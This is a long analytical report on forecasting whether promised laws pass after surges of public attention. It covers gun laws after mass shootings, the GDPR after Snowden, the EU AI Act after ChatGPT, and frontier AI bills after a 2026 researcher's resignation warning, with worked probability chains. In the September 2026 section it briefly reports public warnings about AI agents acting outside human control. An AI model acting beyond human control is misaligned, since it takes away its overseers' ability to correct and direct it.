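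That figure is probably too high. Their 1930s period covers only seven years and their 1970s period runs to mid-1982, so the later periods had more time to accumulate changes. Transport rose only from about 20 changes a decade to 22, and housing, which they left out of the five, was about the same before and after its peak. They also counted reorganisations, which are often easier to carry out than new laws are to pass. Still, the direction of the change supports Downs's view that attention falls after a peak but stays slightly above its starting level.

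### More bills, not many more laws

The best measurements of how a shock affects a legislature come from *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019). The paper covers the 20,409 gun bills introduced in all 50 US states from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law. It compares states in the year after a mass shooting with states that had not had one, controlling for each state's usual level of legislative activity and for national trends. Nobody can predict where a mass shooting will happen, so the difference is probably an effect of the shooting.

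| Change in the year after a mass shooting | All legislatures | Republican-controlled | Democratic-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | +15% | +48% | +11% (not significant) |
| Gun laws enacted | +9% (not significant) | +32% | +7% (not significant) |
| Laws that loosen gun rules | Not reported | +115% | Small fall (not significant) |
| Laws that tighten gun rules | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |

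In an average state, a 15% increase is about 2.4 more bills. About 16% of gun bills became law over the period, so 2.4 more bills should produce about 0.4 more laws. The estimated 9% rise in laws is only about 0.2 more laws, and the true effect could easily be zero. A forecaster who sees a surge in bills after a scandal and expects a proportional rise in laws will therefore probably be too optimistic.

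Attention seems to matter more than the amount of harm. Luca and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that it takes 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides to prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting. An additional hour of gun coverage on the national evening news was associated with 13% more bills. Deadlier shootings also get more coverage, though, so it isn't clear how much of that increase the coverage caused.

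The new laws often did the opposite of what gun control campaigners wanted. Luca and colleagues suggest that the party in power acts on issues it "owns", meaning those it has a reputation for handling well. During these years, supporters of gun rights were better organised and more likely to write to legislators or give money. The shock made the subject urgent, but the legislators in charge still decided what to do about it.

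The results on direction rest on only 37% of the laws, because coders agreed only about half the time on whether a law was tightening or loosening. Shootings that killed ten or more people did lead to more tightening, but that finding comes from just 11 cases. The method also removes anything that affects every state at once, so it would miss the effect of a shooting that changed laws nationwide.

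Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, found even less effect. They compared the disasters that 85 countries suffered in 2007–11 with changes in their disaster policies up to 2015. They measured the number of disasters, deaths, people affected and economic losses relative to each country's own past, because a flood that is routine in one country can be exceptional in another. None of these measures had a clear link to policy change. If anything, countries with worse disasters reported slightly less progress.

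The study used officials' grades of their own countries, from 1 to 5 on 22 activities under a voluntary international framework, rather than counts of bills or laws. An honest official might give a lower grade after a disaster exposes bad planning, even while parliament is passing reforms. Japan's score did not change after the 2011 earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident, although its parliament passed a law creating a new nuclear regulator 15 months later. The study is therefore weak evidence about legislation. It is better evidence against assuming that worse disasters bring bigger reforms, since Chile also suffered exceptional losses but reported the second-largest improvement of any country in the study.

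### Competition for the British government's time

In Britain, public concern can do little for a bill until it reaches the government's programme. In *The Dynamics of Political Attention*, Jennings and John (2009) compared Gallup polls on the most important problem facing the country with the topics in the Queen's Speech from 1960 to 2001. Their model separates the speech's immediate response to a change in concern from its slower return to its normal relationship with public opinion.

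They found an immediate response on the economy, health and employment. The slower response also appeared for education, crime, housing and defence. Many voters care about these subjects in most years, and neither list includes technology.

Slow adjustment helps only if people stay concerned. Suppose, for illustration, that each speech closes 40% of the gap between public concern and government attention, so that two speeches close 64%. If public concern fades before the second speech, little gap remains and the government has no reason to go further.

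A topic in the speech need not become a bill, and a topic can be salient without appearing in the speech. Jennings and John note in *Punctuations and Turning Points in British Politics* that the intense argument over the Iraq War in 2002 and 2003 did not show up in the share of the speech devoted to international affairs. This is less surprising given that the government did not need an Act of Parliament to go to war.

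A shock can also hurt bills on other subjects by taking up the same ministers, officials and lawyers. *Administrating crisis is just a transition* (Bevan and Greene, 2025) counts statutory instruments, the main form of secondary legislation, from 1987 to 2022. Instruments outnumber Acts by about 30 to one and don't need a place in the legislative programme, so ministers should be able to respond to a crisis faster with instruments than with bills. Around Britain's exit from the EU, the number of instruments on trade and foreign relations rose by more than 400%. Almost every other subject got less attention in the years after the 2015 election, and in 2016 ministers made just over 750 instruments, the lowest total up to then.

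Brexit was only one cause. Conservative ministers had told departments to remove three regulations for each new one, and the civil service had been shrinking. The pandemic also began within weeks of Britain's departure in January 2020, so the figures after that date reflect both crises. Even so, a forecaster should probably lower the odds that a pending bill will pass when a large crisis breaks out in another field, though nobody has measured by how much.

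### Shocks that met a bill in progress

Shocks seem to have more effect when there is already a bill to pass. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Congress had been arguing for 14 years about liability for oil spills, partly over whether a federal law should override stricter state ones. Birkland credits the public outrage with ending the deadlock. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990, 17 months after the spill, and it left the state laws in place.

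The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a more complicated case. The Commission proposed it in January 2012. By the spring of 2013, members of the European Parliament had proposed almost 4,000 amendments, and the lead committee had postponed its vote. That June, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents showing how the agency obtained data from American internet companies.

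The committee approved its version in October, about four months later, and the full Parliament backed it in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10. This version raised the maximum fine from the proposed 2% of a company's worldwide turnover to 5%. It also restored a clause limiting transfers of Europeans' data to foreign authorities, which the Commission had dropped from an early draft, reportedly after American lobbying. The final law kept a form of the clause and set the maximum fine at 4%.

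The Council moved much more slowly. National leaders called for timely adoption at a summit in October 2013, but their ministers did not agree on a position until June 2015, two years after the disclosures. The regulation became law in April 2016, 51 months after the proposal and 14 months longer than the AI Act took.

The evidence that Snowden's disclosures sped up the GDPR is thin. Parliament faced an election in May 2014 and would probably have tried to vote before then anyway. The effect on the bill's content is easier to see, because the tougher fine and the restored clause both came after the disclosures began in June 2013. Without the disclosures, the bill might also have been weaker or even moved more slowly. They helped most in Parliament, where the bill's supporters led the negotiations, and least in the Council, where several governments wanted lighter rules.

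### What a surge does to a forecast

A steady 3% monthly hazard gives a 52% chance of a bill within 24 months. If a scandal doubles the hazard for the first three months, the chance of no bill is 0.94<sup>3</sup> × 0.97<sup>21</sup>, or about 44%, so the chance of a bill rises to 56%. The scandal adds only four points, even if it makes headlines every week for two years, because it raises the hazard for only three of the 24 months.

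| What happens to the 3% monthly hazard | Chance of a bill within 24 months |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 52% |
| Rises by 15% for a year | 54% |
| Doubles for three months, then returns to 3% | 56% |
| Triples for three months, then returns to 3% | 60% |
| Doubles for three months, then settles at 5% | 72% |
| Doubles for all 24 months | 77% |
| Doubles for three months, then settles at 2.5% | 51% |

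The 15% row uses the rise in gun bills that Luca and colleagues found, and the row that settles at 5% uses the 66% from Peters and Hogwood. Neither figure comes from promised bills, so they only give an idea of the range.

As a rough rule, the forecast depends on the height of the surge multiplied by its length, so the two matter equally. In practice, length usually makes more difference because it varies more. A surge can last anywhere from three months to two years, an eightfold range, while a lasting eightfold rise in the hazard would be extraordinary. A three-month surge would have to raise the hazard to about 25% a month to match a doubling that lasted the whole period.

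The last row covers the possibility that a surge uses up interest in the subject. If legislators hold some hearings, announce a review and move on, the hazard could settle below its old level. A fall from 3% to 2.5% is enough to cancel the whole gain.

The date of the shock can matter as much as its length. In the earlier example, the monthly hazard was 1% in 20 ordinary months and 10% in four months around a new legislative programme, for an overall chance of 46%. Doubling the hazard for three ordinary months raises the overall chance to 48%, while doubling it for three of the four programme months raises it to 62%.

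### When a shock changes the timetable

The evidence suggests that a shock is most likely to change the date of a law when there is a drafted text, an owner and an open slot in the timetable. The owner must want the law and have real influence over the timetable, so an angry backbencher doesn't qualify. In the gun data, most of the measurable change came from the party that controlled the legislature and had long cared about the issue.

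A bill doesn't always have to be drafted before the shock. In March 1996 a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane, Scotland. The government asked a judge, Lord Cullen, to hold an inquiry, and he reported in October. Within weeks, ministers introduced a bill banning most handguns, and it became law in February 1997, 11 months after the killings. The inquiry gave ministers time to settle a policy, and the report's publication renewed attention when they were ready to legislate.

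An open slot matters most where sessions are short. Luca and colleagues note that a state legislature usually cannot respond to a shooting until its next session. Florida's legislature was in the last weeks of its 2018 session when a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland. Within 23 days, the state raised the minimum age for buying a gun to 21 and allowed courts to remove guns from people judged dangerous. Republicans, who usually oppose gun restrictions, controlled both chambers and the governorship, so a party's usual position isn't a reliable guide to how it will act after a severe enough shock in its own state.

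If the text, owner and slot are all in place, raising the monthly hazard several times over seems reasonable, but only until the slot closes. If the owner or the slot is missing, adding two to four percentage points to a two-year forecast is probably enough. These adjustments are judgements rather than estimates. Exxon Valdez, Dunblane and Parkland are well known partly because laws followed, so they are a biased sample for measuring the effect of attention.

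Even with all three in place, a shock does not change the number of votes a bill needs. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012, the president and the leaders of the Senate majority wanted wider background checks on gun buyers. They had a text and got a floor vote the following April, but the measure received 54 votes and needed 60.

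## Estimate the effect of a surge in attention: frontier AI

Researchers can study decades of shootings and oil spills, but frontier AI has been a public issue for only about four years. The direct evidence is two studies of what interests US legislators in AI, and the aftermath of two shocks: the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and a researcher's resignation from the AI developer Anthropic in September 2026.

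### What gets legislators interested

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes an experiment in which two political scientists and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Each office received a randomly chosen version of the email. Some versions told a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control version only described the think tank. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar on AI.

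Offices that received a story engaged 34% more than the control group, and those that received expert information engaged 28% more. These are relative increases, so if 10 in 100 control offices had responded, about 13 in 100 would have responded to either of the other versions.

Because the emails were randomly assigned, they almost certainly caused the difference. But an office counted as engaged if somebody clicked a link, signed up for the webinar or attended it, and an aide can click a link in seconds. After mass shootings, the rise in bills was clearer than the rise in laws, so a 30% rise in engagement could easily lead to no extra laws.

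Differences between legislatures are more useful to a forecaster. Schiff and Schiff found more engagement in states that had not yet legislated on AI, and in legislatures with more staff and resources. A shock may therefore have the most effect in well-staffed legislatures that have not yet acted on frontier AI, such as those of Massachusetts and Michigan.

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether the public leads Congress's attention to AI or follows it. He compared 4.9 million public tweets carrying the hashtag #AI with 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress and with New York Times coverage, week by week from 2017 to 2019. When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation (a fairly typical swing), members of Congress sent about 1.5 more tweets about AI that week, 22% above their average of 6.7. A similar rise in tweeting by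 Congress was associated with only a 2% increase in tweeting by the public.

Schiff warns against treating the result as causal, because both groups may be reacting to the same event. This matters here because a salience shock is such an event. People who use the hashtag #AI also don't represent voters well.

The link held for tweets about AI and the economy. For tweets about ethics, a category that included safety, the estimate was a 13% increase, which was not statistically significant. The September 2026 warnings were about safety, so this might suggest that their effect on Congress would be weak, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real effect. In the email experiment, state legislators engaged equally with ethical and economic messages.

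### ChatGPT and the AI Act

An event study compares the periods before and after a dated event to test whether the change is larger than would be expected without the event. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 months into the EU's negotiations on the AI Act.

The Council settled its position on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can hardly have shaped that text. It already contained provisions on general-purpose AI, which governments had been discussing since late 2021, but it left the Commission to decide later which duties would apply. Parliament's position of June 2023 and the final Act both spelled out duties for developers. The surge in attention therefore seems to have made the rules for these models more specific, although some rules were probably coming anyway.

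There is little sign that ChatGPT made the EU AI Act pass sooner. Parliament had planned to vote in autumn 2022 and was already late, and negotiators had to finish before the 2024 election regardless. ChatGPT may have slowed them slightly, because the late-2023 dispute over general-purpose models was largely about whether to regulate products like it. Snowden's disclosures similarly changed the GDPR's content more clearly than its date.

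Where no bill was pending, a legal response took much longer.

| Response | Date | Months after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament's position on the AI Act | June 2023 | 6 |
| Voluntary commitments to the White House | July 2023 | 8 |
| President Biden's executive order on AI | October 2023 | 11 |
| Introduction of SB 1047 in California | February 2024 | 14 |
| Signature of the AI Act | June 2024 | 18 |
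| Labour's pledge in the UK | June 2024 | 18 |
| Signature of SB 53 in California | September 2025 | 34 |

ChatGPT did not cause everything in the table. OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023, and other companies soon followed, so attention to AI did not depend on a single event, as attention to a mass shooting does. The rows in the earlier arithmetic where the surge settles at a higher level may therefore fit AI better. Even so, California took almost three years to enact a frontier AI law, and after four years Congress had not passed one.

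### What changed in public opinion in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic after four months, giving up his shares. He wrote on X that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) reported that the post had more than 100 million views within days. Other warnings that month concerned AI agents acting outside human control, so polls measure the effect of the whole month rather than of one post.

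The best series is in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator, a progressive polling project, asks Americans to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who picked AI was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October.

The figure was already rising by about half a point a month before Coxon's post. At that pace, it would have been about 12% in October, which leaves roughly nine points to explain. The shock probably accounts for a good part of that, but the midterm campaign may also have contributed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centers had become prominent in major races.

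AI still ranked well below the cost of living, which 61% of Americans picked, and level with crime and taxes. Fewer people name it when pollsters don't offer a list. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* asks people to name the country's biggest problem in their own words, and only 1% named technology in August and again in September. The September interviews began a week before Coxon's post, so they could have missed much of the effect. But *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found in late October that voters put the economy, health care and the war with Iran first.

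General concern about AI was already high and seems to have moved less. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives, little changed from March. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, which predates Coxon's post, found that attitudes were already worsening.

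Britain looks similar. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed that week's warnings, but 75% of Britons had already told YouGov in December 2025 that they were concerned AI could eventually threaten humanity, so worry had little room to grow. In October, the main concerns in Ipsos' *Seven in ten (70%) Britons expect Labour to increase personal taxes* (2026) were immigration (40%), the economy (31%) and inflation (30%).

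A forecaster should watch how many people rank AI among their priorities, because that measures salience better than asking whether they worry about it. Support for regulation is nearly useless as a signal of change. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development, but majorities that large existed for years without producing a federal law.

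The polls also show that neither party owns the issue. Navigator found majorities for more regulation among both Democrats (74%) and Republicans (61%), and Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either party would handle AI better. After mass shootings, laws changed mainly where a party that had long cared about guns held power. Without such a party, a surge in attention to AI is less likely to bring a bill to a vote, although the lack of partisan conflict may help a bill pass if it gets one.

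### What legislatures and governments did

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within three days of the post. For comparison, all of Congress averaged fewer than seven tweets a week about AI in Schiff's data. But Solender found little urgency among the leaders, who decide which bills get a vote. The House had four working days left before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to spend some of that time on a narrow bill about data centers.

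Some of the proposals were older ones that drew new attention. Representative Ted Lieu, for example, promoted a bipartisan bill he had already introduced to require developers to build a "kill switch" into AI systems. Others were new, including a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI. Several members suggested a select committee on AI, and many Democrats spoke of legislating in 2027 if they won a majority. By early December, Congress had passed none of the several new or revised frontier AI bills before it.

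It takes some care to work out which events after 8 September happened because of the shock.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Already under way before 8 September? |
|---|---|---|
| King Charles meets AI company leaders in Scotland | 17 September | Probably |
| White House accord with AI companies | 29 September | Unclear, but the timing points to the shock |
| California's governor signs AI bills | 30 September | Yes: the session had ended on 31 August |
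| New York City Council hearing on AI bills | 5 October | Unclear, but Coxon's invitation was new |
| British government tables an AI clause | 19 October | Partly |
| Revised or new frontier AI bills in Congress | By early December | Partly |

The national scare could have changed, at most, the governor's decision on California's AI bills, because the legislature had passed them before Coxon wrote anything. The signatures would be the easiest to misread as an effect of the scare, since they came three weeks after it.

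The shock's effect on the British clause is harder to judge, because ministers were already exploring such powers four days before the post and had a suitable bill in the Lords. It may explain why they moved so quickly from exploring the powers to tabling the clause, but it did not revive the separate frontier AI bill.

*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, had asked Coxon to testify while the council considered a package of AI bills. A city council can act while the state legislature is out of session, but it can only pass laws within the city's powers.

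There was little for the shock to change in the EU, where the rules for general-purpose models already applied.

### Voluntary commitments in place of a law

The White House moved further than Congress did. On 14 September, President Trump was dismissing concerns about AI as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026). Fifteen days later, he signed an accord with leading AI companies, which made voluntary safety commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later.

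An accord like this is not a frontier AI law, because a company that breaks its promise breaks no statute, but it may reduce the chance of such a law passing. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how in a study of pollution. Campaigning for a law is costly, so companies can prevent a campaign by voluntarily doing enough that it is no longer worthwhile. Suppose a law is worth 10 to its supporters and winning it would cost them 6, so they would campaign. If companies voluntarily deliver half the benefit, the law adds only 5, and the supporters no longer have reason to campaign.

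The study found that American companies cut toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members and the threat of regulation was therefore greater. This is good evidence that companies act when they fear a law, but weaker evidence about whether the law would otherwise have passed.

The record in AI is mixed. Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, at the height of the attention to ChatGPT, and Biden issued an executive order three months later. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Congress passed no frontier AI law for at least three years after the commitments, so a forecaster who expected them to lead soon to a federal statute would have been wrong.

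On the other hand, much of the text of the laws that did pass came from voluntary practice. SB 53 requires developers to publish the kind of safety plan that several already published. In 2024, Kyle planned to write existing testing agreements into UK law. The accord could also weaken companies' later opposition to a law requiring auditors, since those that have already hired auditors for the White House would lose little.

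In the short run, the accord seems more likely to replace a law in Washington than to help one pass. A president who can point to signed commitments has less reason to press Congress for a bill, and Bloomberg reported that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders he opposed any robust regulation. The accord will have helped the case for a law if a company misses a deadline and members of Congress respond by trying to make the commitments binding. It will have replaced a law if the companies comply and the White House cites that as a reason to reject the pending bills.

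### What three months can show

No legislature has enacted a frontier AI law since Coxon's post, but this is very weak evidence that the shock had no effect. Even the EU's rushed postponement took almost eight months, so a bill begun on 9 September could hardly be law by December.

Three months without a bill is weak evidence about whether the shock had an effect. Suppose a promised bill normally has a 3% chance of appearing each month, and a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the shock doubled that chance or left it alone. The chance of seeing no bill in three months is 83% if the monthly chance doubled and 91% if it did not. After three months without a bill, the forecaster should lower the probability of a doubling only from 50% to 48%.

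Twenty independent legislatures with the same odds would be much more informative. If all of them stayed quiet for three months, the probability of a doubling would fall to 13%. But few state legislatures meet in the autumn, and most will reconvene in January 2027. The number of frontier AI bills introduced by spring 2027 will be the first useful measurement, and the number enacted by summer will be a better one.

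A rise in AI bills between 2026 and 2027 would not prove much either, because their number was already increasing before the shock. Luca and colleagues could compare states that had a mass shooting with states that did not, but Coxon's post reached every state on the same day, so no state can serve as an unaffected comparison.

One way around this is to compare frontier AI bills with bills on another subject. In an invented example, legislators introduce 10 frontier AI bills in 2026 and 25 in 2027, while bills on AI in hiring go from 40 to 60. Frontier bills grow by a factor of 2.5 and hiring bills by 1.5, which leaves a factor of about 1.7 specific to frontier AI. Some of that could still have another cause, such as Illinois's new law giving sponsors a text to copy. If the scare also led legislators to introduce more hiring bills, the comparison would understate its effect.

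Researchers could also use a program like the one that found hitchhikers in Congress to compare the text of each 2027 bill with drafts and failed bills from before September. If Fiefia introduces a near copy of Utah's HB 286, it should not count as a response to the shock, because Fiefia already planned to bring that bill back. A bill with new provisions on loss of control might count.

The November 2026 elections complicate this estimate because they changed the membership of most state legislatures between the shock and the next session. The cleanest comparison would therefore use states where party control and committee chairs did not change.

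## Combine the evidence into a forecast

A forecaster can estimate the chance of each step towards a promised law, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiply these chances together. The British question has two parts: whether the government will introduce a bill by 31 December 2027 that places binding duties on frontier AI developers, and whether such a bill will be law by 31 December 2028. All the estimates and ranges below are judgements informed by the rates found earlier, not results of a formula.

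### The chain for a British bill

| Step | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A King's Speech takes place by October 2027 | 80% | 65–90% |
| That speech names a bill with duties on frontier developers | 15% | 7–30% |
| Ministers introduce the named bill by the end of 2027 | 50% | 30–70% |
| Ministers introduce such a bill by then without naming it in a speech | 2% | 1–5% |
| **Introduction by the end of 2027, by either path** | **8%** | **3–18%** |
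| A bill introduced by then becomes law by the end of 2028 | 80% | 65–90% |
| Ministers introduce a bill during 2028 and it becomes law that year | 2% | 1–4% |
| **Enactment by the end of 2028** | **8%** | **3–18%** |

Sessions of Parliament usually last about a year (Ghazi, 2026, *What is Before Parliament?*), and the present one began on 13 May 2026. Burnham also has a reason to want his own programme, since he inherited the current one from Starmer. But Ghazi counts 17 government bills before Parliament, some of them highly contentious, and slow bills can lengthen a session.

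The 15% starts from the one in four soft promises that reached the next programme as a full bill. It is below that rate because ministers have left AI out of one programme and two of them have since argued publicly against a bill. The 50% allows for the cyber security bill, which appeared 16 months after it was announced in a King's Speech. A frontier AI bill could move faster because ministers could borrow from American state laws, but a speech in October would leave them only two months.

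Multiplying the first three steps gives 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.50, or 6%, and the unannounced bill adds 2 percentage points, for a total of 8%. Four-fifths of that is about 6%, the chance that both parts of the question come true. A bill introduced in early 2028 could still pass in time, which brings the chance of enactment back to 8%.

Multiplying the low ends of all the ranges gives about a 2% chance of introduction, and multiplying the high ends gives about 24%. That spread is too wide, because a forecaster is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at every step. But it should stay fairly wide, because the errors are linked. A government that is keener than it looks would be more likely to name the bill and also quicker to introduce it.

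### If the cyber clause counts

The clause that ministers added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill needs its own chain. It adds almost nothing to the 8% under the strict question, which doesn't count laws that only grant powers.

Suppose the question also counted regulations that ministers make under the clause. The bill has perhaps a 95% chance of becoming law with the clause in it. If it does, the chance that ministers consult and make the regulations by the end of 2028 is perhaps 60%. The chance that those regulations bind the developers of frontier models might be 40%, since operators may end up with most of the duties. The Cabinet Office press release of 12 October presented the changes as protection for services such as hospitals and utilities, and it promised to work out the detail with the operators who would have to deliver them.

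Those three figures multiply to 23%. Adding the chance of the separate bill and subtracting a little for cases where both happen gives about 30%. If the power alone counted as success, the forecast would be about 95%.

So the same facts support a forecast of 8%, 30% or 95%, depending on what counts as fulfilling the British pledge. The choice of definition changes the forecast more than any likely news in the next few months would. Two people who disagree about the forecast should first check whether they are using the same definition.

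### Updating on a new signal

When new evidence arrives, a forecaster can redo the whole chain or adjust the overall probability with a likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the bill is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if the bill is not. The forecaster multiplies the odds by this ratio. The odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability, so an 8% forecast has odds of 0.08 ÷ 0.92, or 0.087.

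A draft frontier AI bill published by March 2027 would be a strong signal that ministers will introduce the bill by the end of that year. Governments introduce most bills without publishing a draft, so the chance of seeing one might be 30% even if a bill is on its way by then. If no bill is coming by then, the chance might be 2.5% rather than zero, because ministers could publish a draft in 2027 and introduce the bill a year later. The likelihood ratio is 12, which raises the odds to 1.04 and the forecast to 51%. Recalculating the chain of probabilities gives a similar answer. With a draft already public, the speech might name the bill with 85% probability and ministers might introduce it on time with 70%, so the result is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.70, or 48%, before adding the 2% for an unannounced bill.

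A minister's speech is much weaker evidence. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary". A minister with a bill in preparation would say something like that perhaps 90% of the time, and a minister without one perhaps 75% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, which would have moved an 8% forecast to 9%.

The rest of the speech probably offsets even that. Narayan recalled that Parliament's early laws on child labour in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and said that no country could deal with AI's challenges alone. A minister about to announce a bill would be less likely to dwell on the limits of law. The press release repeated the promise on the same day, so it is not separate evidence.

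Likelihood ratios also help to check the original estimate. At the 1.4% a month found earlier for soft promises, the chance of a bill in the 13 months to the end of 2027 would be 17%. Going from 17% to 8% implies a combined ratio of about 0.4 for the evidence that rate leaves out, which seems defensible. The most important evidence is Reynolds's interview of 6 December, which might deserve a ratio of 0.3, since a business secretary would be unlikely to rule out a law that colleagues were preparing. Some recent events make a bill more likely. Constantin reports that the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for testing before release to become the norm, and that Burnham told MPs AI had reached a tipping point. If those events have a joint ratio of 1.4, the combined ratio is 0.42.

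The next scheduled evidence is the government's reply to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, due in January. Suppose there is a 35% chance that ministers accept the case for statutory access to models if a bill is coming, and a 7% chance if not. Acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the forecast from 8% to 30%. Refusal has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 (65% divided by 93%) and lowers it to just under 6%. The average of the two forecasts, weighted by the chance of each result, is still 8%. It has to be, because a forecaster who expects the reply to raise the forecast on average should raise it today.

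### Four backward tests

The method can be tried on cases that have already finished, using only what was public at the time.

| Starting point | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, July 2024 | Will ministers introduce a frontier AI bill within 24 months? | 45% | No | 0.20 |
| California, January 2025 | Will SB 53 become law in 2025 with duties on frontier developers? | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
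| New York, June 2025 | Will the RAISE Act become law by 31 December? | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| EU, November 2025 | Will the AI omnibus take effect before 2 August 2026? | 75% | Yes | 0.06 |

The Brier score for a single forecast is (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

In July 2024, Labour's manifesto promise and large majority were evidence for a bill, while the vague wording of the King's Speech was evidence against a quick one. The one-in-four rate for soft promises would have produced a better forecast, but nobody could have used it then because it is based on what happened after 2024.

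In January 2025 SB 53 still lacked the duties that Wiener added that July. To satisfy the question, it had to survive both suspense files (49%), avoid a veto (roughly 85%) and gain duties on developers. I put the chance of gaining those duties at 60%, which is generous because Newsom's experts had not yet reported. Multiplying the three gives 25%. Leaving out the chance of gaining duties gives 42%, which would have scored 0.34.

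The RAISE Act had passed both chambers in June, and New York's chapter amendments make a veto less likely. The forecast is no higher than 70% because developers opposed the bill, a federal ban on such laws was before the Senate, and the governor might act after the deadline. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, Hochul signed on 19 December, 12 days before the deadline. For the omnibus forecast, two quick EU postponements in the previous year suggest fast passage, while the average of about 19 months for all EU laws suggests a slower one.

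The average of the four scores is 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. SB 53 accounts for most of the error. Even if all four probabilities had been exactly right, the expected average would have been 0.21, since a correct forecast of p scores p(1 − p) on average. Luck would typically move the actual average about 0.09 above or below that, so four cases are too few to distinguish a good method from a mediocre one.

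Hindsight probably inflates the scores as well. Anyone choosing a probability for the omnibus now knows that it took effect with six days to spare, and can easily remember the precedents for speed and forget the talks that collapsed in April. The sample is also unrepresentative, since three of the four cases succeeded, compared with only one of the six state bills on IAPP's list. In a fair test, a forecaster would write down probabilities for every frontier AI bill introduced in early 2027 and score them a year later.

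### Prediction markets on AI bills

Prediction markets provide probabilities recorded before the outcome is known. Traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays a dollar and trades at 27 cents implies a chance of about 27%. Polymarket uses real money, while trading on Manifold is mostly with play money.

Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* shows how quickly a price can become informative. On 20 September 2024, nine days before the veto, traders put the chance of a veto at 77%, a signature at 17%, and the bill becoming law without a signature at 6%. Earlier, a participant in the forum discussion *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* had asked what justified a price so far above the usual veto rate of about 15%.

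The traders were right to start above the ordinary veto rate, because that rate covers hundreds of uncontroversial bills and SB 1047 was controversial. If the whole move from 50% to 77% came from Newsom's remark on 17 September about the bill's chilling effect, the remark had a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. Someone who started at 15% and gave the remark the same weight would have reached only 37%.

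Traders were less sure about the RAISE Act. In Manifold's *New York State RAISE Act becomes law?*, the price was 59% in mid-August 2025 and 60% at the end of October. It fell to 49% by 15 December, four days before Hochul signed. Either President Trump's 11 December executive order against state AI laws or the approaching end-of-year deadline could explain the fall. Traders in Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026*, which had almost the same deadline, were a little more confident throughout.

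| Question | Date of price | Implied chance of enactment | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 20 September 2024 | 23% | Vetoed | 0.05 |
| Any California AI safety bill in 2025 | 8 June 2025 | 47% | Enacted | 0.28 |
| RAISE Act, first market | 16 August 2025 | 59% | Enacted | 0.17 |
| RAISE Act, first market | 30 October 2025 | 60% | Enacted | 0.16 |
| RAISE Act, first market | 15 December 2025 | 49% | Enacted | 0.26 |
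| RAISE Act, second market | 2 August 2025 | 63% | Enacted | 0.14 |
| RAISE Act, second market | 6 December 2025 | 70% | Enacted | 0.09 |
| Federal preemption by 3 January 2027 | 24 November 2025 | 38% | Not by early December 2026 | None yet |
| Federal AI safety law by the end of 2026 | 25 April 2026 | About 27% | Not by early December 2026 | None yet |

The second row comes from Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*, and SB 53 met its terms that September. The backward forecast for the RAISE Act (70%) was more accurate than that summer's market prices, but it was chosen after the outcome was known, so it isn't evidence that the method beats a market.

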